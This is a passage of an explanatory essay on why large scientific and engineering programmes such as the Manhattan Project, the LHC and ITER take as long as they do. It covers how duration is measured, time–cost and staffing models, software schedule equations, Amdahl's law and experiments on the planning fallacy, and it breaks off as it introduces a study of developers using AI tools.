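# What determines how long large scientific and engineering programmes take

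## How programme length is measured and what might determine it

A large scientific or engineering programme is an organised effort, made up of many projects, to reach one stated technical goal, such as a bomb, a Moon landing or a particle accelerator. Such programmes vary widely in length. The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, tested a weapon in July 1945, about three years after President Roosevelt handed the construction work to the Army. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which physicists at the European laboratory CERN collide protons, carried its first beam in September 2008, more than 24 years after the first official workshop about it. Policymakers cite the fast programmes as models, and people who forecast when advanced AI will arrive also draw on the history of these programmes. Part of the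 gap between three years and 24 comes from which events are chosen as the start and end of each programme.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The Manhattan Project has at least five possible start dates, based on Gosling's (2010) *The Manhattan Project*, a history for the US Department of Energy. Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb in August 1939. The government spent its first $6,000 on the research in February 1940. Roosevelt gave initial approval in January 1942, put the Army in charge of building the plants in June, and approved detailed production plans in late December. The bomb test on 16 July 1945 came about six years after the first of these dates and about two and a half years after the last.

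The LHC also has several possible start and finish dates. CERN's *LHC Milestones* traces the idea to the early 1980s, before CERN had built the earlier collider whose tunnel the LHC now occupies. CERN's *The Large Hadron Collider* gives the first official recognition of the concept as a workshop in March 1984, and CERN's governing council approved construction only in December 1994. For the finish, CERN lists a first beam in September 2008, first collisions in November 2009 and the first collisions at 7 TeV, half the design energy, in March 2010. The machine reached its design luminosity, a measure of how many collisions it can produce, on 26 June 2016, according to CERN's *LHC Report*. CERN Courier's *The LHC completes its third run* (2026) puts the final run, which ended in June 2026, at 13.6 TeV. The LHC never reached its design energy of 14 TeV, so if finishing means reaching full performance,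 the machine as first designed did not finish.

The choice of starting event greatly affects the comparison. The LHC took eight times as long as the bomb if its 24 years from the Lausanne workshop are compared with the Army's three. The ratio drops to a little over two if the bomb is counted from Einstein's letter and the LHC from the council's vote. Both comparisons mix different kinds of starting event. From early proposal to first working device, the bomb took about 6 years and the LHC about 24.5. From approval of construction plans, the bomb took about 2.5 years and the LHC about 13.7. When the starting events match, then, the LHC took roughly four or five times as long.

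Duration, then, is the time from a stated starting event to a stated finishing event, and a figure that leaves out either event is hard to use. Other well-known programmes have equally soft edges:

- **Apollo**, which put astronauts on the Moon. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* dates NASA's first landing plans to 1959. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the decision of Congress to fund the programme in 1961.
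- **The Human Genome Project**, which read the sequence of human DNA. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Timeline*, from the US government's genome institute, begins with a meeting in December 1984, almost six years before the official start.
- **ITER**, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. Physics World dates its conception to 1985. Its seven members signed the agreement to build it in November 2006.
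- **The James Webb Space Telescope**. It began in the late 1990s as a proposed replacement for the Hubble telescope, according to Universe Today's *It Looks Like James Webb's Launch Date is Going to Slip*. Dreier (2021), in *How much does the James Webb Space Telescope cost?*, counts development spending from 2003.

| Programme | Earlier start | Later start | Finish | Years from each start | Cost, in money of the time |
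|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Aug 1939, Einstein's letter | June 1942, Army takes over construction | July 1945, first test | 6.0 / 3.1 | $2.2 billion |
| Apollo | 1959, first plans | 1961, Congress funds it | July 1969, first landing | 10 / 8 | $25.8 billion |
| Human Genome Project | Dec 1984, first meeting | Oct 1990, official start | April 2003, 92% of the sequence | 18.3 / 12.5 | about $3 billion |
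| Large Hadron Collider | March 1984, workshop | Dec 1994, approval | Sept 2008, first beam | 24.5 / 13.7 | CHF 6.5 billion |
| ITER | 1985, conception | Nov 2006, agreement to build | 2034, planned start of research | 49 / 28 | tens of billions of euros |
| James Webb Space Telescope | late 1990s, proposal | 2003, development spending | Dec 2021, launch | over 20 / 18 | $9.7 billion (NASA's share) |

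The figures in the cost column are even less reliable than the dates. CERN's 6.5 billion francs include staff, but CERN's *Cost comparisons* gives 4.6 billion, and neither figure covers the main tunnel, which CERN had already dug for the earlier collider. The genome figure is too broad. Only a small fraction of it went to sequencing human DNA, according to the Department of Energy's *Budget*, and the rest paid for work on other organisms, new technology and ethics. For Apollo, the Congressional Research Service gives $19.4 billion and The Planetary Society gives $25.8 billion.

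### Why more staff may not move the finishing date

Some tasks can run side by side, but a serial step cannot start until an earlier one has finished. The critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the programme's shortest possible duration. An invented example of a small accelerator with five tasks illustrates this.

| Task | Has to wait for | Months |
|---|---|---|
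| Design the machine | nothing | 6 |
| Build the hall | the design | 10 |
| Make the magnets | the design | 18 |
| Install the magnets | the hall and the magnets | 4 |
| Test the machine | installation | 2 |

The chain through the hall takes 6 + 10 + 4 + 2 = 22 months. The chain through the magnets takes 6 + 18 + 4 + 2 = 30 months, so that chain is the critical path and the accelerator takes 30 months. If the managers double the building crew and finish the hall in five months instead of ten, the hall stands empty for longer and the accelerator still takes 30 months.

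Extra staff in the magnet workshop would help, up to a point. If the workshop makes the magnets in 12 months, the total falls to 24. Cutting the magnet work by ten months, to eight, shortens the total by only eight months, to 22, because the hall then takes longer than the magnets and the critical path runs through it instead.

The managers could also try concurrency, which means starting a later phase before the earlier one has finished. If the workshop begins on the magnets three months into the design, the accelerator takes 27 months, but a late design change could turn finished magnets into scrap. The Manhattan Project took this kind of risk. According to Gosling's chronology, workers broke ground for the first full-size plutonium reactor in August 1943, about ten weeks before the small pilot reactor first ran.

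Spending can speed up a programme only after a lead time, which is the time between deciding on an investment and being able to use what it buys. If managers order a second magnet production line in month 6 and it takes 14 months to set up, it comes into use in month 20, when the old line has only four months of work left. Large programmes tend to spend early for this reason. Apollo's spending, for example, peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing.

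Adding staff to the Webb telescope project could not have removed one of its delays. In March 2021 NASA officials expected the launch to slip again because of faults in the rocket, which NASA's international partners had to resolve, according to *James Webb Space Telescope*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO).

### Late against which forecast?

Schedule overrun is actual duration minus the duration forecast at a stated decision date. It therefore depends on the forecast as much as on the work, and a programme that takes decades can have no overrun if its forecast was accurate.

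The atomic bomb programme was one of the fastest large programmes on record, yet it finished later than some early forecasts and far over budget. Gosling's history gives three of these forecasts. In May 1941 a scientific committee under the physicist Arthur Compton advised that a bomb would certainly not be ready before 1945. In July a British committee thought one could be ready in about two years. In March 1942 Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, told Roosevelt that a bomb was possible in 1944 if everyone hurried. The test in July 1945 was consistent with Compton's advice, but came two years after the British date and at least six months after the date Bush had called possible. Costs overran by much more. The Congressional Research Service gives an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and an eventual cost of $2.2 billion, about fifteen times as much.

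The planners of the Human Genome Project expected it to take 15 years from 1990 and announced its completion after twelve and a half. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project* partly credits a deliberate focus on technology development for the early finish. The early finish also depends on a lenient definition of completion, since the 2003 sequence covered 92% of the genome and still had almost 400 gaps. A different consortium filled them in March 2022, so the project would have finished 17 years late if its goal had been the complete sequence.

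Webb's overrun depends on which planned launch date it is measured from. GAO's *Lessons from Ongoing Major Projects Can Inform Management of Future Space Telescopes* (2021) put the December 2021 launch 90 months behind schedule, which implies a planned launch in mid-2014. That schedule dates from 2009. When NASA first approved the telescope, it was expected to launch between 2007 and 2011, according to the Space.com article *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope may miss March 2021 launch*. Measured from those dates, it launched ten to fourteen years late.

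ITER's managers changed the programme's finishing event partway through, so the size of its delay depends on which event is measured. The 2016 schedule had a first plasma, a brief low-energy test of the machine, in 2025. The schedule in ITER (2024) drops that test and starts research in 2034 with a more complete machine, which could fairly be called a nine-year delay. But full magnetic energy slipped by only three years, from 2033 to 2036, and operation with deuterium and tritium, the fuel mixture that matters for power, slipped by four, from 2035 to 2039. Pietro Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, called the old first plasma "really rather symbolic", as Science|Business reported in *ITER fusion project confirms more delays and €5B cost overrun*. That description suited ITER, but it was also reasonable. The four-year figure is probably the best measure of the slip, because it compares the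 same event in both schedules.

An overrun can therefore come from slow work, an optimistic forecast or both. People commonly forecast that a task will take less time than similar tasks have taken, which psychologists call the planning fallacy. Evidence that planners were too optimistic does not explain why the work took 14 years rather than seven.

### Six candidate causes

The same few causes recur in explanations of fast and slow programmes: missing knowledge, the amount of physical work, money per year, coordination, the quality of management, and political priority or permission. In practice they occur together. ITER, for example, attributed its new schedule to late deliveries, quality problems, issues with the regulator, Covid and unrealistic plans, without indicating how much each contributed. Telling the causes apart requires evidence that would favour one over the others.

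Knowledge is missing when nobody can yet perform a step at any price. For example, the 2003 human genome sequence had gaps because the methods of the day could not read some highly repetitive stretches of DNA. If missing knowledge limits a programme's speed, separate well-funded teams should get stuck at the same point, and a team that later learns the answer should get past it quickly. Managers cannot schedule a discovery, but they can hedge by funding several different solutions at once (parallel approaches).

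Physical work can take a long time even when people know what to do, because there is a lot of it. Its duration should grow with the number of magnets or the tonnes of concrete, and a second copy should take nearly as long as the first. Spending gives limited evidence of how much this work contributes to a programme's length. According to figures from Brookings, the Manhattan Project had cost $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, of which 84% went to the production sites at Oak Ridge and Hanford and 4% to the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos. The evidence is limited because a cheap step can be on the critical path while an expensive one has months to spare.

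A programme's yearly funding affects its length separately from its total funding. According to CERN, its council approved the LHC in two stages to avoid enlarging the laboratory's budget, and contributions from Japan, the United States, India and other non-members then sped up the work. Evidence that yearly funding limits the pace would be work that is ready to start but waits for next year's budget, and finishing dates that move when the budget changes. A simple correlation between cost and duration is not enough, because delays also raise costs. GAO found that Webb's cost rose to $9.7 billion because the longer schedule kept the contractor's workforce on the job. The time–cost trade-off, or how much time extra money can save, probably varies a great deal between programmes.

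Coordination causes delay when separate groups must fit their work together. Its signs are finished parts that wait for unfinished ones, components that do not fit, and decisions that need many signatures. The number of partners is a poor measure of this delay. The genome project spread its sequencing over 20 centres in six countries and finished early, most likely because each centre could read its share of the DNA without waiting for another. ITER's partners have to make parts of a single machine, so their work must fit together.

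Although management is the easiest cause to assert, it is perhaps the hardest to show, because observers tend to call managers good once a project has succeeded. Better evidence would be a change of leadership that altered the pace while the task and budget stayed the same, or errors that ordinary care would have prevented. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021) attributes the telescope's troubles partly to its enormous complexity and partly to workmanship. Only the workmanship problems are clear evidence of poor management, but a single fault can still be ambiguous. Hardware on the cover of Webb's sunshield came loose during a test in 2018, and NASA allowed five and a half months for what GAO described as a design issue.

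The last possible factor is politics. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Manhattan Project and Apollo both answered a perceived foreign threat and had one clear goal, which federal energy research lacked. These conditions plausibly sped up the work, but the comparison relies on two famous successes that also had plenty of money. Political priority often speeds up work by increasing the budget. Gosling describes the bomb effort as moving, by spring 1942, from "too little money and no deadlines" to ample money and too little time. The effect of permission is easier to isolate, because a programme may have to stop on a particular day without it. In October 1941 Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development without further authority. Physics World reported that the French nuclear regulator briefly halted ITER's assembly in early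 2022 over concerns about radiation shielding. If permission sets the pace, work should stop and restart on the dates of such decisions, whatever the state of the technology or the budget.

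## Models of time, money and team size

Money and coordination are the easiest of the six candidate causes to put into equations. Economists did so in the 1950s and 1960s for American weapons projects, and software engineers followed in the 1970s. Their models estimate how much sooner a given project would finish if its managers spent more money or hired more people, which is a narrower question than why one programme took three years and another 24.

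### The time–cost curve

In a 1962 book on weapons projects, the economists Merton Peck and F. M. Scherer drew the time–cost trade-off as a curve, with project length on the horizontal axis and cost on the vertical. *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited* (Scherer, 2011) reproduces the curve and lists the ways managers can shorten a project. They can assign more staff, though each extra person adds less than the one before. They can overlap steps (concurrency). They can also pursue several approaches in parallel, paying for some that turn out to be unnecessary. These methods all become more expensive the further managers push them, so the curve steepens as the schedule gets shorter.

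Very slow projects also cost more, because overheads such as management, buildings and test sites continue every month. In an invented example that shows both effects, overheads cost $1 million a month and the work itself costs $900 million divided by the number of months, so halving the time doubles the cost of the work.

| Months | Overheads, $ million | Work, $ million | Total, $ million |
|---|---|---|---|
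| 15 | 15 | 60 | 75 |
| 20 | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| 45 | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| 60 | 60 | 15 | 75 |

The cheapest schedule is 30 months. Cutting it to 20 costs an extra $5 million, and cutting another five months costs $10 million more.

General Bernard Schriever, who ran the US Air Force's ballistic missile programme, insisted at an informal meeting in the early 1960s that there was no trade-off between time and cost, because the quickest approach was also the cheapest. In the invented project, he would be right whenever the managers planned to take more than 30 months. Cutting the schedule from 45 months to 30 would save $5 million. Scherer thinks Schriever had this overhead effect in mind, which seems a fair reading. The curve alone cannot show how many real projects run slower than their cheapest schedule.

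One reason to run a project so slowly is a yearly budget limit. The 30-month schedule costs $2 million a month and the 60-month schedule $1.25 million. A government that can spend only $1.25 million a month therefore waits twice as long and pays $15 million more in total.

Going faster than the cheapest schedule makes sense if the result is valuable enough. Peck and Scherer's rule is to keep speeding up until the cost of saving one more month equals the value of using the result for a month. For the invented project, the best schedule is 20 months if a month's use is worth $1.25 million and 15 months if it is worth $3 million.

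Researchers can rarely measure the curve, because nobody runs the same development project twice at different speeds. *Time-Cost Tradeoffs* estimated it for 20 projects that set up factories abroad with American technology, and found that shorter schedules cost more. Cutting the schedule by 1% raised costs by a larger percentage in large projects and in those using technology that no one had yet used commercially. These results give the curve some support, though building a factory around existing technology is easier to plan than building the first atomic bomb.

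### Nelson's fighter aircraft

The economist Richard Nelson showed in 1961 that a second attempt at the same problem can save both time and money. His example, as Scherer recounts it, is a new fighter aircraft. The air force has several possible designs and does not know which are good. Each has a 40% chance of being good, and finding out requires building a prototype, which takes 20 months and costs $10 million, and flight-testing it. Turning a good design into a working aircraft then takes another 20 months and $50 million, while a poor one takes another 50 months and $100 million.

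With a single prototype, the expected figures are:

- Time: 20 + (0.4 × 20) + (0.6 × 50) = 58 months
- Cost: 10 + (0.4 × 50) + (0.6 × 100) = $90 million

If the air force builds two prototypes in parallel, it has to develop a poor design only when both are poor. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so:

- Time: 20 + (0.64 × 20) + (0.36 × 50) = 50.8 months
- Cost: 20 + (0.64 × 50) + (0.36 × 100) = $88 million

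The second prototype costs $10 million. There is a 24% chance that the first prototype is poor and the second is good, in which case the second saves $50 million of development. The expected saving is therefore $12 million, which is $2 million more than the prototype costs.

A third prototype reduces the chance that all the designs are poor to 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216:

- Time: 20 + (0.784 × 20) + (0.216 × 50) = 46.5 months
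- Cost: 30 + (0.784 × 50) + (0.216 × 100) = $90.8 million

This prototype saves only $7.2 million of expected development cost, which is $2.8 million less than its price. The air force is therefore trading $2.8 million for 4.3 months.

Scherer points out that Nelson left out the option of trying designs one after another. In a three-stage series, the air force builds one prototype and develops it if it is good. If it is poor, the air force drops it and builds a second, then a third if necessary. It develops the third whatever the tests show. It expects to build 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 = 1.96 prototypes, which take 39.2 months and cost $19.6 million. Development adds (0.784 × 20) + (0.216 × 50) = 26.5 months and (0.784 × 50) + (0.216 × 100) = $60.8 million. The totals are 65.7 months and $80.4 million.

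| Strategy | Expected months | Expected cost, $ million | Cost if each month of waiting also costs $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage series | 65.7 | 80.4 | 146.1 |
| One prototype | 58.0 | 90.0 | 148.0 |
| Two in parallel | 50.8 | 88.0 | 138.8 |
| Three in parallel | 46.5 | 90.8 | 137.3 |
| Four in parallel | 43.9 | 96.5 | 140.4 |
| Five in parallel | 42.3 | 103.9 | 146.2 |

The best strategy depends on how much each month of delay costs. At Nelson's figure of $1 million a month, three prototypes in parallel are slightly better than two. Of the strategies in the table, the series is best if a month costs less than about $0.5 million, and four in parallel become better than three at about $2.2 million. Adding prototypes cannot bring the expected time below 40 months, because even a good design needs 20 months of testing followed by 20 months of development.

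With these costs, Nelson's second prototype pays for itself only if the chance of a good design is between about 28% and 72%. A second prototype is probably unnecessary if most designs are good and unhelpful if most are poor. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, an earlier RAND memorandum by Nelson (1959), recommends parallel projects most clearly where the technical advance is large, the best option is uncertain and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system.

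### The rising price of speed

Scherer (1966), in *Time-Cost Tradeoffs in Uncertain Empirical Research Projects*, asked whether the trade-off holds more generally. In his basic model, there are several known approaches to a problem. Each takes one period, costs the same and has the same chance of success, and only one needs to succeed. With ten approaches that each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one works is 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The table shows this case for approaches that take a year and cost $1 million each.

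| Schedule | Expected years | Expected cost, $ million | Extra cost per year saved, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 4.46 | 4.46 | |
| Two at a time | 2.48 | 4.96 | $0.25 million |
| Five at a time | 1.33 | 6.64 | $1.5 million |
| All ten at once | 1.00 | 10.00 | $10.3 million |

Expected cost rises at an increasing rate as expected time falls. This is because an early success makes the remaining approaches unnecessary, and managers who run every approach at once give up that chance to save money.

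Scherer found that this pattern holds when approaches differ in cost or in their odds of success. Learning from failures improves the odds of later attempts, which makes waiting more attractive, but finishing faster still costs more. The cheapest schedule starts with a few approaches and tries more in each period. For 60 approaches with a 5% chance each, spread over six periods, that means 6, 7, 8, 10, 12 and 17 approaches in successive periods. This schedule saves only 3.3% compared with trying ten per period.

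The pattern can fail when parallel approaches help one another. Teams may exchange ideas, share equipment too expensive for one project, or work harder because they are competing. A very slow schedule could then cost more than a moderately fast one, as it does on the part of the Peck–Scherer curve where overhead makes slow schedules more expensive. Scherer doubted that such effects would reverse the trade-off over its whole range. He thought that people learn more from earlier attempts than from simultaneous ones, and that parallel teams in one organisation tend to share their leaders' narrow approach. That seems plausible, but he admitted that there was little evidence either way.

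Parallel work also looks better if one success is not enough. A laboratory that tries 50 materials at once may find several that work and can choose the best, rather than stopping at the first success, which may be mediocre.

In practice, the best plan may be to try some approaches at the same time and others later. Scherer later calculated the most profitable schedules for approaches that each had only a 1% chance of success. Spreading them over two years instead of one raised profits substantially, even though the expected time grew from 1 year to 1.42 years. Adding a third and fourth year raised profits only a little more.

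### Adding people to a late project

These models assume that each approach has a fixed cost and duration. But a team carries out each approach, and a larger team may not be faster. Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of a large operating system at IBM in the 1960s, made the best-known statement of this when he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later (Brooks's law).

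Training is one reason that adding people to a project may not shorten it. Suppose ten programmers have three months of work left, or 30 person-months (a person-month is one person's work for a month). Their manager adds five newcomers, who produce nothing for two months and each take up half of an experienced colleague's time. In those two months the team completes 15 person-months of work instead of 20. The 15 people then need one more month to do the remaining 15 person-months, so they finish when the original ten would have.

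Communication can then make the project late. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk to each other, or 45 pairs for ten people and 105 for fifteen. If each of the 60 extra pairs takes 2% of one person's time after the training, the enlarged team finishes about three days later than the original ten would have. If the manager had hired the newcomers with six months left instead of three, the project would have finished about three weeks early. Brooks's law is therefore mainly an argument against hiring late, and gives little reason to keep a team small from the start.

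Large teams lose a greater share of their work to coordination, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. If each pair loses 2% of one person's work, 50 people who all deal with one another do the work of about 25, and 100 people do the work of one. Organisations avoid this by dividing the work. Ten teams of ten, with one person from each team dealing with the other teams, have 495 pairs instead of 4,950 and do the work of about 90 people. This works only if the task splits cleanly, as the sequencing of the human genome did. *Approaches to Calculating Systems Engineering Schedule in Parametric Cost Models* (Gaffney, Valerdi and Ross, 2009) gives the limit on splitting tasks as one reason why every project has a shortest possible duration.

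The 2% figure is invented, and only tests that vary the size of a team can show how large the real losses are.

### Schedule equations for software

Software engineers have something that the weapons economists lacked, which is records of many broadly similar projects. COCOMO, a cost model that the engineer Barry Boehm first published in 1981, estimates effort from the size of a program and then duration from effort. The USC Center for Software Engineering's *COCOMO II Model Definition Manual* (2000) uses this equation for an average large project:

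duration in months = 3.67 × (effort in person-months)^0.328

The model's developers fitted its constants to 161 projects. In the model, a program of 100,000 lines takes about 587 person-months of effort, or 29.7 months with an average of 20 people. Duration grows roughly with the cube root of effort, so a project that needs eight times the effort takes about twice as long and has about four times the staff. The duration is counted from when the project's developers have agreed on the requirements, so it leaves out the time spent deciding what to build.

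The cube-root relation has held up fairly well. *Impossible Region Revisited*, published by QSM, a company that sells estimating software, puts duration at 2.0 times the cube root of effort for projects completed in this century, compared with multipliers of 2.15 and 2.5 in the early work. But the relation compares large projects with small ones and may partly reflect how managers usually staff them. It does not show how much time extra staff would save on a particular project.

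COCOMO has a separate set of penalties for shortening a schedule. Finishing in 85% of the normal time takes 14% more effort, and finishing in 75% takes 43% more. The manual gives no figure for anything shorter. For the 100,000-line program, the 25% cut saves about seven months and nearly doubles the average team, from 20 people to 38.

Lawrence Putnam, who founded QSM, proposed a much harsher penalty in the 1970s. Putnam, in *Example of an Early Sizing, Cost and Schedule Estimate for an Application*, relates the size of a program to effort and time:

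size = C × effort^(1/3) × time^(4/3)

C stands for the technology the developers use. For a program of fixed size, effort is proportional to 1/time⁴, so halving the time takes 16 times the effort. In Putnam's example, a program of about 98,000 statements takes 23.6 person-years if the team has two years, and 35.4 person-years if it has 1.81 years, which he considered the fastest possible schedule. Harvey Mudd College's teaching page *Putnam, Norden, Rayleigh Curves* calls the range of shorter schedules an impossible zone, where no number of people is enough.

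The evidence for the fourth-power rule is weak. Putnam said that records of about 400 systems confirmed his equation, but according to *Putnam's software equation debunked* (2024), a Shape of Code blog post that retraces the derivation, the rule rests on a line through just nine projects. The line relates productivity (size divided by effort) to what Putnam called difficulty (effort divided by time squared). Effort appears in both ratios, so they tend to move in opposite directions even if size, effort and time are unrelated. *Putnam's Effort-Duration Trade-Off Law* (Suelmann, 2014) applied Putnam's method to unrelated random numbers and still obtained a trade-off.

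Independent data did not support Putnam's rule. In *Time-Sensitive Cost Models in the Commercial MIS Environment*, Jeffery (1987) found that changes in the duration of business software projects had no consistent effect on effort. When Shape of Code plotted data from Jeffery's 47 projects as Putnam had plotted his, the points looked randomly scattered.

The rule's defenders restrict it to a middle range. A column in Communications of the ACM argues that most projects follow the curve, but that very rushed and very slow ones cost more than it predicts. QSM's *Familiar Metric Management* limits the rule to a range of about 30% in time. Even within that range, QSM's own data suggest that larger teams save little time. In one comparison, projects with large teams took 8.9 months on average and projects with small teams took 9.1. However, managers may have given the harder projects larger teams,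 in which case the comparison understates what the extra people achieved.

COCOMO's penalties are uncertain too. In *Effect of Schedule Compression on Project Effort*, Yang, Chen and colleagues compared two ratings of how rushed each of the 161 projects was, one from the people who reported the project and one from the model. The ratings agreed for only 26 projects. Yang and colleagues also recalculated the penalty for finishing in 75% of the normal time, and got 94% from the original data and 62% from a later set. People had reported a cut that large for only 12 of the 161 projects.

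Gaffney and colleagues show that the effect of a shorter schedule on effort can vary greatly between sets of data. They give three equations based on real projects. When the schedule shrinks, effort rises in one, barely changes in another and falls in the third.

| Source of the estimate | Change in effort to finish 25% sooner |
|---|---|
| COCOMO, 1981 version | +23% |
| COCOMO, 2000 version | +43% |
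| Yang and colleagues, later data | +62% |
| Yang and colleagues, original data | +94% |
| Putnam's fourth-power rule | +216% |
| Gaffney and colleagues, three data sets | +29%, +2%, −18% |

Part of this spread probably comes from cause and effect running both ways. A project that hits technical trouble takes more effort and more time, so longer schedules go with higher costs. A project that managers rush may instead cost more but finish sooner. Statistics on finished projects mix the two cases, so they cannot establish how much it generally costs to finish sooner.

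### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives how much faster a whole project becomes when some of its phases speed up a great deal and others do not. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about computers with many processors, but the arithmetic applies to any sequence of steps.

A programme with 16 months of design followed by 8 months of building and testing takes 24 months. If new tools make design ten times faster, design takes 1.6 months and the programme takes 1.6 + 8 = 9.6 months, which makes it 2.5 times as fast. If design took no time, the programme would still take 8 months, so faster design can never make it more than three times as fast.

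In general, if a fraction f of the original time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. Here f is two thirds and s is ten.

The law also shows that the best place to spend money changes as design gets faster. At the start, doubling the speed of design saves eight months, and doubling the speed of building and testing saves four. Once design is ten times faster, doubling its speed again saves only 0.8 months, while doubling the speed of building and testing still saves four.

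The 8-month floor assumes that the second phase stays the same. Better design could reduce the number of tests a machine needs, and the programme would then take less than 8 months. But fast, cheap design could tempt managers to build and test more versions, which would lengthen the programme. People who apply the law to AI research face the same uncertainty about which steps will stay slow.

### Approaches that nobody has listed

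Every model in this section starts from a known set of tasks or approaches. In Nelson's model, the air force already has its fighter designs. In COCOMO, the developers have agreed on what to build, and applying Amdahl's law requires a list of phases and their lengths. Scherer explicitly assumed that managers can identify many potential approaches at the outset, though each has a low chance of success.

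*The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* defends this assumption by arguing that many possible strategies for solving scientific problems are public knowledge. That is often reasonable. In 1942 the planners of the atomic bomb could name five ways to make the material for it. Ten years earlier, before anyone had discovered nuclear fission, nobody could have drawn up such a list, and a government could not have predicted from its budget how long it would have to wait for one.

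The expected times in these models are too short when the list of approaches may be incomplete. In the example with ten approaches, trying all of them at once takes one year. There is an 11% chance that none works, but in Scherer's formula the project still ends after that year because the managers give up. His later calculation, with a 1% chance per approach, gives an expected time of exactly one year for a plan that fails 34% of the time. A government that must reach its goal would then have to find another approach, and the models contain no estimate of how long that takes.

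Planners also have to guess how likely each approach is to succeed. Scherer notes that the ranking of the five methods for the bomb by their perceived prospects changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Parallel approaches may also share a weakness. If Nelson's two fighter designs relied on the same faulty engine, they would succeed or fail together, and the second prototype would add $10 million to the cost without saving any time.

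## Experiments on time estimates and team size

Experiments can identify causes better than records of finished projects can, because researchers choose who works under which conditions. Whole programmes are too expensive to experiment on, so the experiments use student theses, software tasks that take about two hours, and short tests for AI agents (programs that carry out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser).

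### Forecasts for a thesis

*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) asked 37 psychology students at a Canadian university when they would hand in the final-year thesis they were close to finishing. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, or 64% longer. Only 30% finished by the date they had predicted. The averages exclude four students who still had not finished two semesters later.

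The students also estimated when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could. These estimates averaged 48.6 days, and fewer than half of the students finished within their own estimate. Almost everyone should finish by a true worst-case date, so the students' underestimates can't be explained only by a habit of giving the hopeful date.

Smaller tasks also ran late:

| Task | Students | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted date |
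|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-year thesis | 37 | 33.9 | 55.5 | 30% |
| Coursework planned for the next week | 97 | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37% |
| Personal tasks planned for the next week, such as fixing a bicycle | 78 | 5.0 | 9.2 | 43% |
| Coursework planned for the next two weeks | 78 | 6.0 | 7.1 | 44% |

The average overrun ranged from 18% to 84%, so there is no standard factor for correcting students' forecasts, let alone governments'. Students who predicted a later date for their thesis still tended to finish later (correlation 0.77).

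Later research has found the same bias in many personal, academic and work-related tasks, according to *Backward planning*, a paper that tests whether people forecast better when they plan a task from end to start. Buehler and colleagues cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers, like students, consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls at power stations would take.

### Why the forecasts are too short

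The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who named the planning fallacy in 1979, thought it came from the kind of information people use to make forecasts. They suggested that people mostly work out the steps a task will take rather than look at how long similar tasks took. A plan of the steps rarely includes delays such as an illness or a broken printer.

Buehler and colleagues checked this by recording students as they thought aloud about a forecast. About 71% of their thoughts concerned plans for the task, 7% concerned past experience and 3% concerned problems that might come up. That fits the theory, but the few students who mentioned the past were no more likely to finish on time.

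A better test varied what people thought about before making a forecast. The researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour and was due in one or two weeks, and the computer recorded when each student finished. One group only forecast when they would finish. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled this too, then worked out when they would finish the tutorial if it went the same way, and described how that might happen.

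| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted date | Average error, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Recalled past assignments | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Recalled them and applied them to the tutorial | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling past experience had almost no effect on students' forecasts until they had to apply it to the current task. Even then, individual forecasts were no more accurate, but they were too long about as often as they were too short, so the errors cancelled out in the average. This would help an agency that forecasts a hundred projects more than one that forecasts a single project. It is also unclear whether using past experience caused the change, because students in the third group also had to imagine a slower version of events, which might have been enough by itself.

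The students' memories would have been a poor guide, because they recalled usually finishing about a day before a deadline but finished the tutorial three to five days before it. Other students overestimated the finishing times that the group given no prompt had underestimated. They predicted 8.5 days on average, against an actual 6.8. These results give only partial support to reference class forecasting, which bases a forecast on the record of similar projects instead of on the plan.

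Students were just as optimistic when the researchers had told them that their forecasts would be checked, so a wish to impress whoever is asking probably does not explain the bias. Buehler and colleagues accept that sponsors of large projects may also understate the time on purpose to win approval, but their students had no funding to win. Honest people therefore make the same error, though the experiments cannot show how much of a real programme's overrun comes from honest error.

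*The Planning Fallacy* (Brunnermeier, 2008) offers a different account, in which people underestimate how long a task will take and also spread their effort badly, leaving most of it to the end. The tutorial results fit this well. Students took a week to finish an hour's work, so they spent nearly all of that time on other things. Those with a one-week deadline finished in 4.3 days on average, and those with a two-week deadline in 9.1. The researchers had assigned the deadlines at random, so the deadline caused the difference.

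Changing the deadline changed when the students finished, while changing their forecasts made no clear difference. This is probably the study's most useful result for understanding how long programmes take. But a deadline can only remove idle time, and the students had a lot of it.

### Programmers with AI tools

Forecasters can also be wrong about how much a new tool will help. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The tasks took about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on each one.

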